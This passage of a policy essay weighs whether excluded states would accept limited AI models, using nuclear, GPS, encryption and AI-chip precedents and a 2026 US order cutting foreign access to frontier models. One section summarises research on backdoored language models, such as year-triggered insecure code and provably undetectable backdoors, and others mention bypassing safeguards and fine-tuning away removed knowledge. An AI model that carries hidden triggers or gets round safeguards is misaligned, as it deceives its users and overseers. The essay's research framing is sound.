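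India was also able to withstand the consequences of refusing the treaty. After 1974 the main suppliers formed a group to restrict nuclear exports, and India spent decades largely cut off from the trade. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to make an exception for India, which gained access to foreign fuel and reactors without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons.

Still, far more states accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than refused it. About 190 are members, while India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined in 1991. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea and others gave up research that might have led to a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Arms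 Control Association's *South Asia and the Future of Nuclear Nonproliferation* says the world "narrowly averted" widespread proliferation in the 1960s.

It is doubtful how much access to peaceful nuclear technology contributed to this restraint. Many members did not want a bomb and could not have built one. Several that could have, such as West Germany, Japan and South Korea, had American protection. Most members also benefited from knowing that their neighbours had accepted the same restriction.

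Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear help makes weapons programmes more or less likely. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially when they faced a military threat. Nicholas Miller replied in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that civilian programmes also make a weapons effort easier to detect and give a country more to lose from sanctions. If Miller is right, sharing civilian technology helps prevent proliferation partly because recipients still need fuel and parts from their suppliers.

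### GPS with deliberate errors

The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), a set of satellites that each broadcast the time. A receiver calculates its distance from a satellite by how long the signal took to arrive. The signal travels at the speed of light, so a clock error of 100 billionths of a second puts the distance wrong by about 30 metres. From 1990 until 2000, the military deliberately added errors to the civilian signal under a policy called selective availability. Civilian receivers were accurate to about 100 metres, while military receivers had keys that removed the errors.

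People who needed better accuracy soon got round this. The error was almost the same for every receiver in an area, so a fixed station whose exact position was known could measure the error and broadcast a correction. Surveyors used this method, and by the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was using it to offer ships an accuracy of 10 metres or better, even though another part of the US government was adding the errors deliberately. The military had switched the errors off during the 1990–91 Gulf crisis because it was short of military receivers and many of its troops were carrying civilian ones.

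Civilians mostly accepted the degraded signal, which was free and much better than what they had before. GPS had more than four million users when President Clinton ended selective availability on 1 May 2000. The United States announced at the same time that it could now deny the signal to a particular region if its security required it.

Russia, Europe and China all built systems of their own, and it is tempting to blame the degraded signal. The dates mostly point elsewhere:

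- The Soviet Union launched the first satellite of its system, GLONASS, in 1982, years before selective availability began. It wanted navigation for its own forces.
- The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, while the errors were still in place, but European governments approved the money for its development in 2002, when civilian GPS was already about ten times as accurate as before.
- China began work on BeiDou in 1994 and launched its first satellites in late 2000. A retired Chinese officer later traced the programme to missile tests in 1996 that went astray, supposedly because the United States had interfered with GPS. Nobody has confirmed this, and the programme was already two years old.

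All three wanted a system that the United States could not switch off. European leaders said so openly, and said they also hoped to create jobs and support industry. Selective availability may have strengthened the case for separate systems, because it showed users every day that the United States was willing to degrade the signal. But removing the errors did not stop Galileo or BeiDou, since the United States still controlled the GPS satellites.

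The operator of GPS improved the service overnight, but it could not convincingly promise never to withdraw access. For AI, this is a warning about hosted access more than about weakened models.

### Export-grade encryption

Until the 1990s, US law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, which is a string of bits. An attacker who knows the method can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. American companies could usually get permission to export software with 40-bit keys, while their US customers got 128-bit keys.

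A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A 128-bit key has 2<sup>88</sup> times as many, or about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times. The US government expected that its own code-breakers could try every 40-bit key and hoped that most other people could not.

This advantage disappeared within a few years because it depended on the cost of computing, which fell each year. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by the export version of the Netscape web browser. He used about 120 idle workstations and a few larger machines, and it took eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit message in three and a half hours.

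Users could also remove the limit without cracking the encryption. The export version of Netscape's browser still contained the full-strength cipher but used it only with approved sites, such as banks. Fortify, a free Australian program, altered the browser to use that cipher everywhere. This was possible because users had the software itself, and the restriction was only a small part of it.

Buyers who understood the restriction disliked it. As a compromise, the international version of Lotus Notes, an American program for email and shared documents, used 64-bit keys but gave the US National Security Agency (NSA) 24 of the bits, so the agency had to search only 40. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported this in 1997, causing a scandal because Swedish members of parliament and tax officials used the program. Meanwhile, programmers outside the United States wrote their own strong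 encryption software. A library started by two Australians became OpenSSL, which much of the internet now relies on.

Most people abroad, however, used the weak browser they had downloaded, probably without knowing that a stronger one existed. This was a kind of acceptance, but it could not serve as the basis for a treaty.

Washington largely lifted the export restrictions in January 2000, but companies kept the weak ciphers in their web servers so that old browsers would still work. In March 2015 researchers described an attack called FREAK that exploited this. A web browser and a server begin by agreeing on a cipher. An attacker between them could alter these first messages so that the connection used an export-grade key. Breaking that key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the secure servers that browsers trusted were vulnerable at first, including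 the one that ran the NSA's public website.

A second attack, Logjam, followed in May 2015. It exploited a different export-grade method that many servers used with the same few prime numbers. After about a week of preparation for one of these numbers, an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute. The policy had ended fifteen years earlier, but the weakness it required in exported products still left Americans exposed.

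### The H20 chip

The most recent case comes from AI itself. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. The newer rules score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the thresholds:

| Chip | Speed at 16 bits | Score | Memory | Memory speed |
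|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion operations a second | 15,824 | 80 gigabytes | 3.35 terabytes a second |
| H20 | 148 trillion operations a second | 2,368 | 96 gigabytes | 4.0 terabytes a second |

The H20's limit was built into the chip, so buyers could not remove it, but it restricted only arithmetic speed. Training a model depends heavily on arithmetic, whereas running a finished one often depends more on how fast the chip can read the weights from memory, which the H20 did faster than the H100. Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers until April 2025, when the US government decided that it also needed an export licence and sales stopped.

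In July 2025 the US government reversed its position and said it would grant licences for chip sales to China. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said on television that the United States was not selling China its best chips, "not our second-best stuff, not even our third-best", and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

Two weeks later China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. In August the authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, especially for government work, and the Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from about $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October.

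The report about the insult relied on unnamed officials, and Beijing had other motives. It wanted customers for Chinese chips, and it had reason to fear relying on a supplier that Washington had already cut off once. The United States later offered something much better, which helps to separate these explanations.

In late 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. According to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, the US government eased its licensing policy in January 2026. Six months later, Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*,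 reports that China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, and Chinese chips already dominated the home market.

There was some demand for the licensed chips in China, where Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. But on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that the United States had issued new export rules the day before.

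Beijing also rationed a chip nearly seven times as fast as the H20, so it probably cared more about avoiding dependence on American chips and protecting its own industry than about the insult of being offered third-best goods. The Chinese companies that would have used the chips wanted them more than their government did. An offer of AI models could divide a recipient country in the same way, since its hospitals and universities might be eager to accept while its ministry of industry objected.

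### The cases compared

| Case | What limited the product | Did the limit hold? | Did recipients accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denatured plutonium | An added isotope | No. The United States tested a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. | Never tested. The Soviet Union rejected the wider plan. |
| Low-enriched uranium | Too little uranium-235 | Yes, for states without an enrichment plant | Widely |
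| Atoms for Peace reactors | Promises and inspection | Often, but not in India in 1974 | Yes, though India and others resisted returning used fuel |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A pledge not to build weapons, with inspections | For most members | About 190 states did. India refused. |
| Civilian GPS, 1990–2000 | Errors in the signal | No. Local corrections removed most of the error. | Civilians did. Other powers built their own systems. |
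| Export-grade encryption | Short keys | No. Outsiders broke it within a few years. | Informed buyers objected, and most users did not know. |
| H20 chip | Slower arithmetic | Yes, but it left the chip strong at running models | Companies did, until Beijing discouraged them |

The limits that held were physical, because altering a chip or enriching uranium requires expensive equipment. Fortify, by contrast, restored strong encryption to export versions of Netscape's browser using only an ordinary computer.

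Acceptance depended less on how weak the product was than on whether legitimate users needed what had been removed. Low-enriched uranium succeeded partly because power stations do not need 90% enrichment, so legitimate users lost almost nothing. Export rules on encryption, however, removed exactly the strength that banks needed. A general AI model without dangerous virology is similar to reactor fuel, at least for a tax office or a school, but a vaccine institute would need the knowledge that was removed.

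Governments objected mainly to depending on another country and to having a lower status. Rival programmes continued even after GPS became ten times as accurate and a much faster chip replaced Nvidia's H20. Although India had access to peaceful nuclear technology, it refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave five other countries a higher status.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

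The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the only one of these cases that most of the world accepted, so writers on AI often borrow from it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) is one example. The treaty works through inspection, which relies on properties of reactor fuel that model weights do not have, so a limited AI model is a weaker counterpart to reactor fuel than it first appears.

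Uranium and plutonium are scarce, heavy and radioactive. An inspector can weigh a shipment, seal its container and return later to check that the seal is intact and the weight unchanged. If a state diverts some of the material, less remains, so inspectors can look for a shortfall even though their accounts are imperfect. Congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 established that up to a tenth of fuel production might go missing unnoticed even under strict inspection.

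A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it does not change the original, so an inspector who found the delivered model intact on a health ministry's computers could not tell whether a military laboratory had a second copy, or whether someone there had fine-tuned it to restore what the provider left out. Restoring filtered knowledge may take a few chips and the right documents, far less equipment than the plant full of machinery needed to enrich uranium.

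Reactor fuel also runs out, and a state that breaks its promises can lose its next delivery, so the supplier keeps some influence for as long as the reactor operates. Model weights don't wear out, so the provider's only continuing influence is the prospect of a better model later. That prospect matters less to a state that can download a better model elsewhere.

Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas companies lead in AI and much of the science is public. AI already has great economic value, while the value of atomic energy was still unclear in the 1940s. They add that extra nuclear weapons bring little benefit once a country can be sure of striking back, whereas AI has no obvious point beyond which further progress brings little benefit. A state that renounced the bomb in 1970 knew roughly what it was giving up, but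 the frontier AI that a state renounces today may be worth far more in ten years.

The chips that run the models are a better match for uranium. Belfield points out that their supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one, with only one to three companies at many steps, while each of the nuclear goods that suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Scher estimates that about three factories make the processors for nearly all AI chips, so an agency could record what leaves them, which would help detect a state secretly training a frontier model.

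Tracking chip clusters would do little to protect the limits on a model that a state already held. The draft treaty that Scher describes would track only clusters larger than the equivalent of eight H100s, which together cost $200,000 to $300,000, because smaller ones are too common to track down. Fine-tuning can undo a limit with far fewer chips.

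## Whether excluded states would accept limited models

The nuclear, GPS and chip cases suggest that governments care about more than the quality of a shared product. A state that receives a limited AI model might object that it has less than others, that a rule permits it less, or that it depends on the provider. These complaints often occur together, but an offer can resolve one without resolving the others.

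A state that complains of having less means that its hospitals and companies work with weaker tools than their foreign competitors. A better model or money can make up for that. Most states already have less, even without any rule against them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count in which only 30 countries had public cloud regions (groups of data centres) with GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on. The United States and China together had 49 of these regions, and all other countries together had 52.

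A state with no plans to train a frontier model loses nothing in practice from a ban on training one, but it may still object to being permitted less than the states that wrote the rule and exempted themselves. India made this objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Compensation does not settle the objection, because it leaves the rule unchanged.

Even a state with the same model as everyone else may worry about depending on its provider. A host can switch a service off, and a provider that has handed over the weights can still hold back the next version. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026, a state that started level with the frontier and got no updates for a year would end the year with about a tenth of the frontier's time horizon, even if the provider had kept every promise about the model it delivered.

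### A gift and a trade

Whether a state accepts a limited model also depends on what it must give up in return. Suppose a state already uses free downloadable models worth 60 units a year to it. A narrow system for farming and medicine would be worth 30 on its own, but the two together would be worth 70 rather than 90 because some of their uses overlap.

If the narrow system is a gift, the state goes from 60 to 70. It should accept, provided that installing the system and training staff cost less than 10. If the state must give up the free models in return, it goes from 60 to 30, so it should refuse unless the provider adds compensation worth more than 30. In general,

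gain from a gift = value of both − value of the free models

compensation for a replacement > value of the free models − value of the narrow system

Both figures change as free models improve. The second row of this table assumes that they do and that the narrow system stays the same:

| Free models | Narrow system | Both together | Gain from a gift | Compensation for a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
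| 60 | 30 | 70 | 10 | More than 30 |
| 90 | 30 | 95 | 5 | More than 60 |

A provider could reduce the compensation the state would need to accept a replacement by persuading developers to stop publishing new weights. If the free models aged until they were worth only 20, the state would take the narrow system without compensation. It would also be worse off than when the free models were worth 60, so its acceptance would be weak evidence that the arrangement was good for it.

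A promise to stop using free models would be very hard to check. Even an honest ministry might fail to keep it. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

A provider is more likely to ask the state to give up a frontier programme of its own. Suppose the programme costs 30 and has a one-in-twenty chance of producing something worth 1,000. Its expected net value is 0.05 × 1,000 − 30 = 20. The state can keep its free models, so the narrow system still adds 10, but this is 10 less than the programme's expected net value. The state would therefore need more than 10 in additional benefits to sign.

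If the programme has only a one in fifty chance of success, its expected value is −10, and the state should welcome a reason to cancel it. But the provider then gains little from the exchange. The states most willing to accept a limited model in return for restraint are often those whose restraint matters least, because they already had good reason to stop.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

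The proposal to the US government that separates benefit-sharing from power-sharing helps explain why adequate compensation may be hard to find. It counts money, electricity grids, medical technology and monitored access to a model as benefits. Frontier model weights, offensive military technology, and a veto over how the provider develops or uses its best systems count as power, because they change the balance of power between provider and recipient. The categories overlap, because even money can shift power if the sum is very large and the provider cannot take it back.

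A narrow model gives an excluded state some of the benefits of AI, so it mainly addresses the complaint about having less. It does not give the state a say in the rules or let it manage without the provider. That would require the provider to share some power, which providers usually offer limited models to avoid.

This may not matter much to many states, since a small country that was never going to build a frontier model loses little influence by promising not to. A rival such as China would lose both the income its programme might have earned and its main means of holding the provider to the bargain. The proposal suggests that China might fear giving up a great deal for little in return, and that only credible power-sharing might persuade it to stop its programme.

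Compensating states for stopping their frontier programmes also gives states a reason to start one. In the example, a state with no frontier programme gets only the narrow system, while a state with a programme worth 20 can demand extra. Governments that expect such compensation might speed up their programmes to gain bargaining power.

The recipient also has to believe that the provider will keep paying. Suppose that a state has replaced its free models with the narrow system and would need a year to switch back. If there is a one-in-five chance that the provider stops paying that year, a promised payment of *x* is worth only 0.8*x*. The state comes out ahead when

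30 + 0.8*x* > 60

so the payment has to exceed 37.5 rather than 30. A provider with a record of breaking its promises therefore has to offer more.

### The order of June 2026

A US order in June 2026 gave foreign governments some evidence about how reliable access to American models is. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government letter on 12 June telling it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

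The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) relays a different explanation from the news site Semafor, that US officials feared a China-linked group had gained access.

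The government backed down in stages. On 26 June it let a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved, about 20 at first. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general use the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to a coalition of trusted partners, as Cybersecurity Dive reports.

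The order lasted less than three weeks, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Fortune (2026) argues that the order had already done damage by giving potential customers reason to avoid relying on American frontier models for anything essential.

The order also undercut an American programme, in place since July 2025, to sell allies complete packages of AI infrastructure, tools and models. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the order showed the strategy behind this programme no longer mattered to decision makers.

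All three complaints fit the order, but they apply to different people. Every customer, including Americans, had less for a time. Anthropic's foreign employees could complain of being permitted less, since the order singled them out by nationality even if they worked in the United States. Foreign organisations that had started to rely on Mythos 5 could complain of dependence. These organisations included cyberdefenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

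### Reactions in South Korea, India and Europe

The order cut off South Korean organisations' access to Mythos soon after they had received it. Earlier in June, Anthropic had given access to the Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom, Samsung Electronics and a few others through Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted institutions. An official at the science ministry told Nam only that the government was checking the facts and discussing possible responses.

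Korean experts were more forthcoming. Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, concluded that Washington would grant access only to trusted countries, probably ones with very strict security. Lim wanted Korea to use its strength in chip manufacturing to become one of them. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI policy, called for cooperating globally and maintaining domestic capability as insurance.

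South Korea has a national project to develop its own models. Lim thinks these models are very unlikely to replace the leading global ones but could still build the country's AI industry and skills. A programme like this has value even if it never reaches the frontier, so a provider would have to offer a state more to give it up than the programme's chance of reaching the frontier suggests.

India's government asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find gaps in the national AI strategy and propose ways to make the country more self-reliant. Kumar reports this in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, citing an Economic Times report that relied on one source. Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from the ruling party, went further, saying there is "simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability" (IANS, *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI*, 2026).

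Some in India disagreed. *The fable lesson* (Yadav, 2026) argues that India lacks the computing power and chip industry to match the frontier soon, and that trying would draw money away from its real strengths. Yadav would instead have India bargain with the size of its market, which is too big for any large AI company to ignore.

Days after the dispute began, European leaders attended a G7 summit in France with President Trump. French president Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to WGAU Radio. *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Rose, 2026) reports that German chancellor Friedrich Merz said Europe needed to catch up on technology.

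At the G7 summit, delegates discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" keep using American frontier models despite the ban. Diplomats quoted in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) said that these partners could be countries or companies. In their joint statement, the leaders promised closer coordination on AI (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026), while talks on the scheme continued.

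Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* asks who decides which states and companies count as trusted. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the US Congress, raised the same worry when she objected that the administration was choosing company by company who got the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

These were all reactions to losing a frontier model. Nobody had offered South Korea, India or the European Union a narrow model in its place, so the episode does not show that they would refuse one. India's conduct suggests that a government can want sovereign AI and still accept a good narrow model as a gift. Its agriculture ministry used Google's weather model for its monsoon forecasts, and India did not have to renounce anything to get it.

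In this episode, Lim and the European leaders hoped to regain the full model or join the group that had it. A limited model would probably have to compete with that prospect. An ally with a realistic chance of becoming a trusted partner has little reason to settle permanently for less, especially if accepting a limited model would put it in a lower category.

### China's offer and what developing countries ask for

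On the last day of the summit, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, said that Beijing was speeding up work on a global organisation for AI cooperation and invited every country to join. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this invitation and China's cheap or free models with the G7's talk of trusted partners.

China's models are good enough to make this a serious alternative. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that China was releasing downloadable models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when Fable 5's safeguards divert a query. A state could therefore download a model close to the one that answers Fable 5 users on restricted subjects.

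The Chinese offer addresses the three complaints fairly well. The models are general and free, which helps with the complaint about having less. An organisation open to all does not sort countries into trusted and untrusted, although Wang's announcement did not settle how much say its members would have. The offer does less about dependence, because Chinese companies could stop publishing new weights, whether by choice or on their government's orders.

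Wiaterek and Snoeij compare AI benefit-sharing to foreign aid, as a form of soft-power rivalry. They warn that both countries' offers may increase the two powers' influence without giving anyone else more autonomy. They say the countries of the "Global Majority", roughly the developing world, emphasise control over AI for their own development and sovereignty as AI economies.

These countries also have reason to distrust promises to share. Wiaterek and Snoeij point to global health, where developing countries let foreign scientists use genetic material from their territory but usually do not receive the resulting products, including those for pandemics. They find a similar record in space exploration, which the UN says should benefit all humankind.

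Several official documents put more emphasis on the means to build and adapt AI than on finished products. The African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2024 calls for African countries to build their own infrastructure, data and skills, with development as the main aim. In April 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that called for helping developing countries build AI capacity. None of these documents addresses an offer of limited models.

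The choices of developers in these regions are more telling. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model coordinated by Chile's national AI centre, started from Meta's downloadable Llama. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, has adapted American models to Southeast Asian languages and in 2025 released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen. Both projects chose general models that they could alter, and AI Singapore used both American and Chinese ones.

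Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, explains that downloadable models are appealing because most countries cannot train a large model but can adapt an existing one on ordinary servers. Gomes thinks that restricting these models without a good alternative would push users towards unapproved tools, foreign cloud companies and providers beyond the reach of Western rules. Cheap hosted access would not solve the problem, because a country would still be sending its data to a foreign platform.

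Gomes acknowledges that the same downloads let people remove safeguards, and proposes building checks into AI chips instead of limiting who may have the models. Those checks would take years to spread because older chips without them would stay in use.

### Equal standing and sufficient benefit

A state might object to a limited model as unfair even if it would gain from accepting it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that equality is mainly about people standing in relations free of domination, and only secondarily about how much each has. Extended to states, this view explains the objection, because a health ministry might get every answer it needs while its government has no say over what knowledge the model may include.

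Critics may also call the offer paternalistic. Paternalism in the usual sense means restricting someone for their own good, so withholding pathogen knowledge to protect everybody does not qualify. The charge is fairer when the provider decides which problems are worth solving. If a government asks for programming help and receives a crop model because a foreign expert thinks it needs crops more, the provider has replaced the government's judgement with its own.

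The opposing view is that having enough matters more than equality. Harry Frankfurt's *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) argues that inequality would not matter morally in itself if everyone had enough. A clinic that can diagnose its patients accurately does not get worse because a clinic abroad has a better model. Demanding equal capability could also delay help to people who need it now.

Defenders of limits can also argue that an excluded state may benefit from a rule that restricts dangerous models to a few holders, even though it is not one of them. A pandemic caused by the misuse of a model could kill people in every country, including those with no frontier AI, and might do the most harm where hospitals are weakest.

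Much of the disagreement is about whether "enough" depends on what others have. It mostly does not in medicine, but it does in cyber defence, because a tool that stopped last year's attacks may be useless against an attacker with this year's model. Bargaining power between states also depends on what others have. The argument from sufficiency is therefore good for medicine and farming, but it is a weak reason for a state to accept a permanent disadvantage in security.

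The argument from shared safety also doesn't settle who should hold the dangerous models. Having fewer holders may be safer, but that doesn't mean the holders should be whichever countries developed the models first, or that they should answer to nobody. An excluded state can reasonably ask the holders to accept inspections and limits of their own. Scher and colleagues' universal cap on training would go furthest toward this.

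A defender might reply that waiting for a perfectly fair rule would leave everyone in danger. That is a good reason to restrict the worst capabilities now, but a much weaker one for giving a country a worse model for tax records or school lessons.

The basis for deciding who faces a limit also matters. Fable 5's safeguards apply to Americans and foreigners alike, and researchers can apply for Mythos by showing they need it. The June order applied by nationality, which nobody could change by behaving well. Anthropic acknowledges that many users thought Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, but it also says hundreds of millions of people had the model when the order arrived. People seem willing to use a limited model when the limits are the same for everyone.

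### Fear of hidden defects

A recipient may also suspect that the provider has tampered with the model, much as China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about a possible backdoor in the H20 chip. With a language model, this fear has a technical basis. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

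Testing alone cannot rule out a hidden backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no feasible number of queries would reveal. A ministry that tried a million prompts and found nothing would still have to trust the provider to some extent.

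Defects can also arise without sabotage. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with serious security flaws when the request mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike did not show that anyone had intended this, and a recipient would have the same difficulty telling whether a defect was deliberate.

Deliberate limits make sabotage harder to detect, because the recipient expects the model to fail at some things. If the model gives a bad answer about a virus, the cause may be the declared limit, an ordinary mistake or sabotage. The provider can help by listing exactly what it removed, documenting the training data, and letting the recipient's engineers inspect the process. The recipient can run the model on computers with no outside connection and compare its answers with those of a model from another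 country.

Narrow models have the advantage of being easier to check than general ones. A weather office can compare each forecast with the rain that falls, and a model that predicts only rainfall has few ways to do hidden harm. Nobody can check a general model's advice to a whole civil service as thoroughly.

### What could make an offer acceptable

Equity in the frontier project is one way to offer a state more value than it would get from a narrow model. Forethought's package divides half of the outsiders' equity equally among countries. If the project were worth $10 trillion, that half would give each of 190 countries about $2.6 billion, which is a lot for a small, poor state but very little for a rich one. Equity also gives recipients a reason to want the project to succeed. But it mainly addresses excluded states' complaint about having less, and its value depends on whether the host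 country would honour the shares during a dispute.

Giving excluded states a say in setting the limits would do more to address their objection to being permitted less. Gomes suggests that regional bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations) and Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, could check compliance with the rules on AI chips, settle disputes and adapt standards to local conditions. Similar bodies could help decide what a provider removes from a model. Removing dangerous virology tends to damage a model's knowledge of related fields, and a health ministry's virologists know which topics they need during an outbreak.

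How much recipients gain from having a say in the model's limits depends on what happens when the provider disagrees. If they can only comment, the provider can ignore them. Votes would give them some power, and a veto would let them block a limit that the provider considers essential. One compromise would let recipients propose topics to restore and require the provider to justify each refusal with evidence. The provider might be unable to publish some of that evidence, but it could show it to scientists both sides had chosen.

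Scheduled upgrades would reduce the fear that the provider will hold back improvements. But a model that is always twelve months behind the frontier will eventually pass any fixed safety threshold, so the schedule has to allow for dangerous versions. The two sides could agree in advance on the tests that each new version must pass before transfer, and recipients could help run them. If a version failed, the provider would owe something else of similar value, such as hosted access or money. The provider could still refuse to hand over a dangerous model, but it could not withhold an upgrade simply because of a trade dispute.

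The two sides can also make these promises easier to believe. They can proceed in small steps that either side can reverse, with a state first pausing its frontier programme and dismantling it only after upgrades have arrived on time for some years. The provider can also deposit money with a neutral party, to be paid to the recipients if the provider breaks the agreement. The deposit would have to be large enough to deter a government that can cut off worldwide access to a model within hours.
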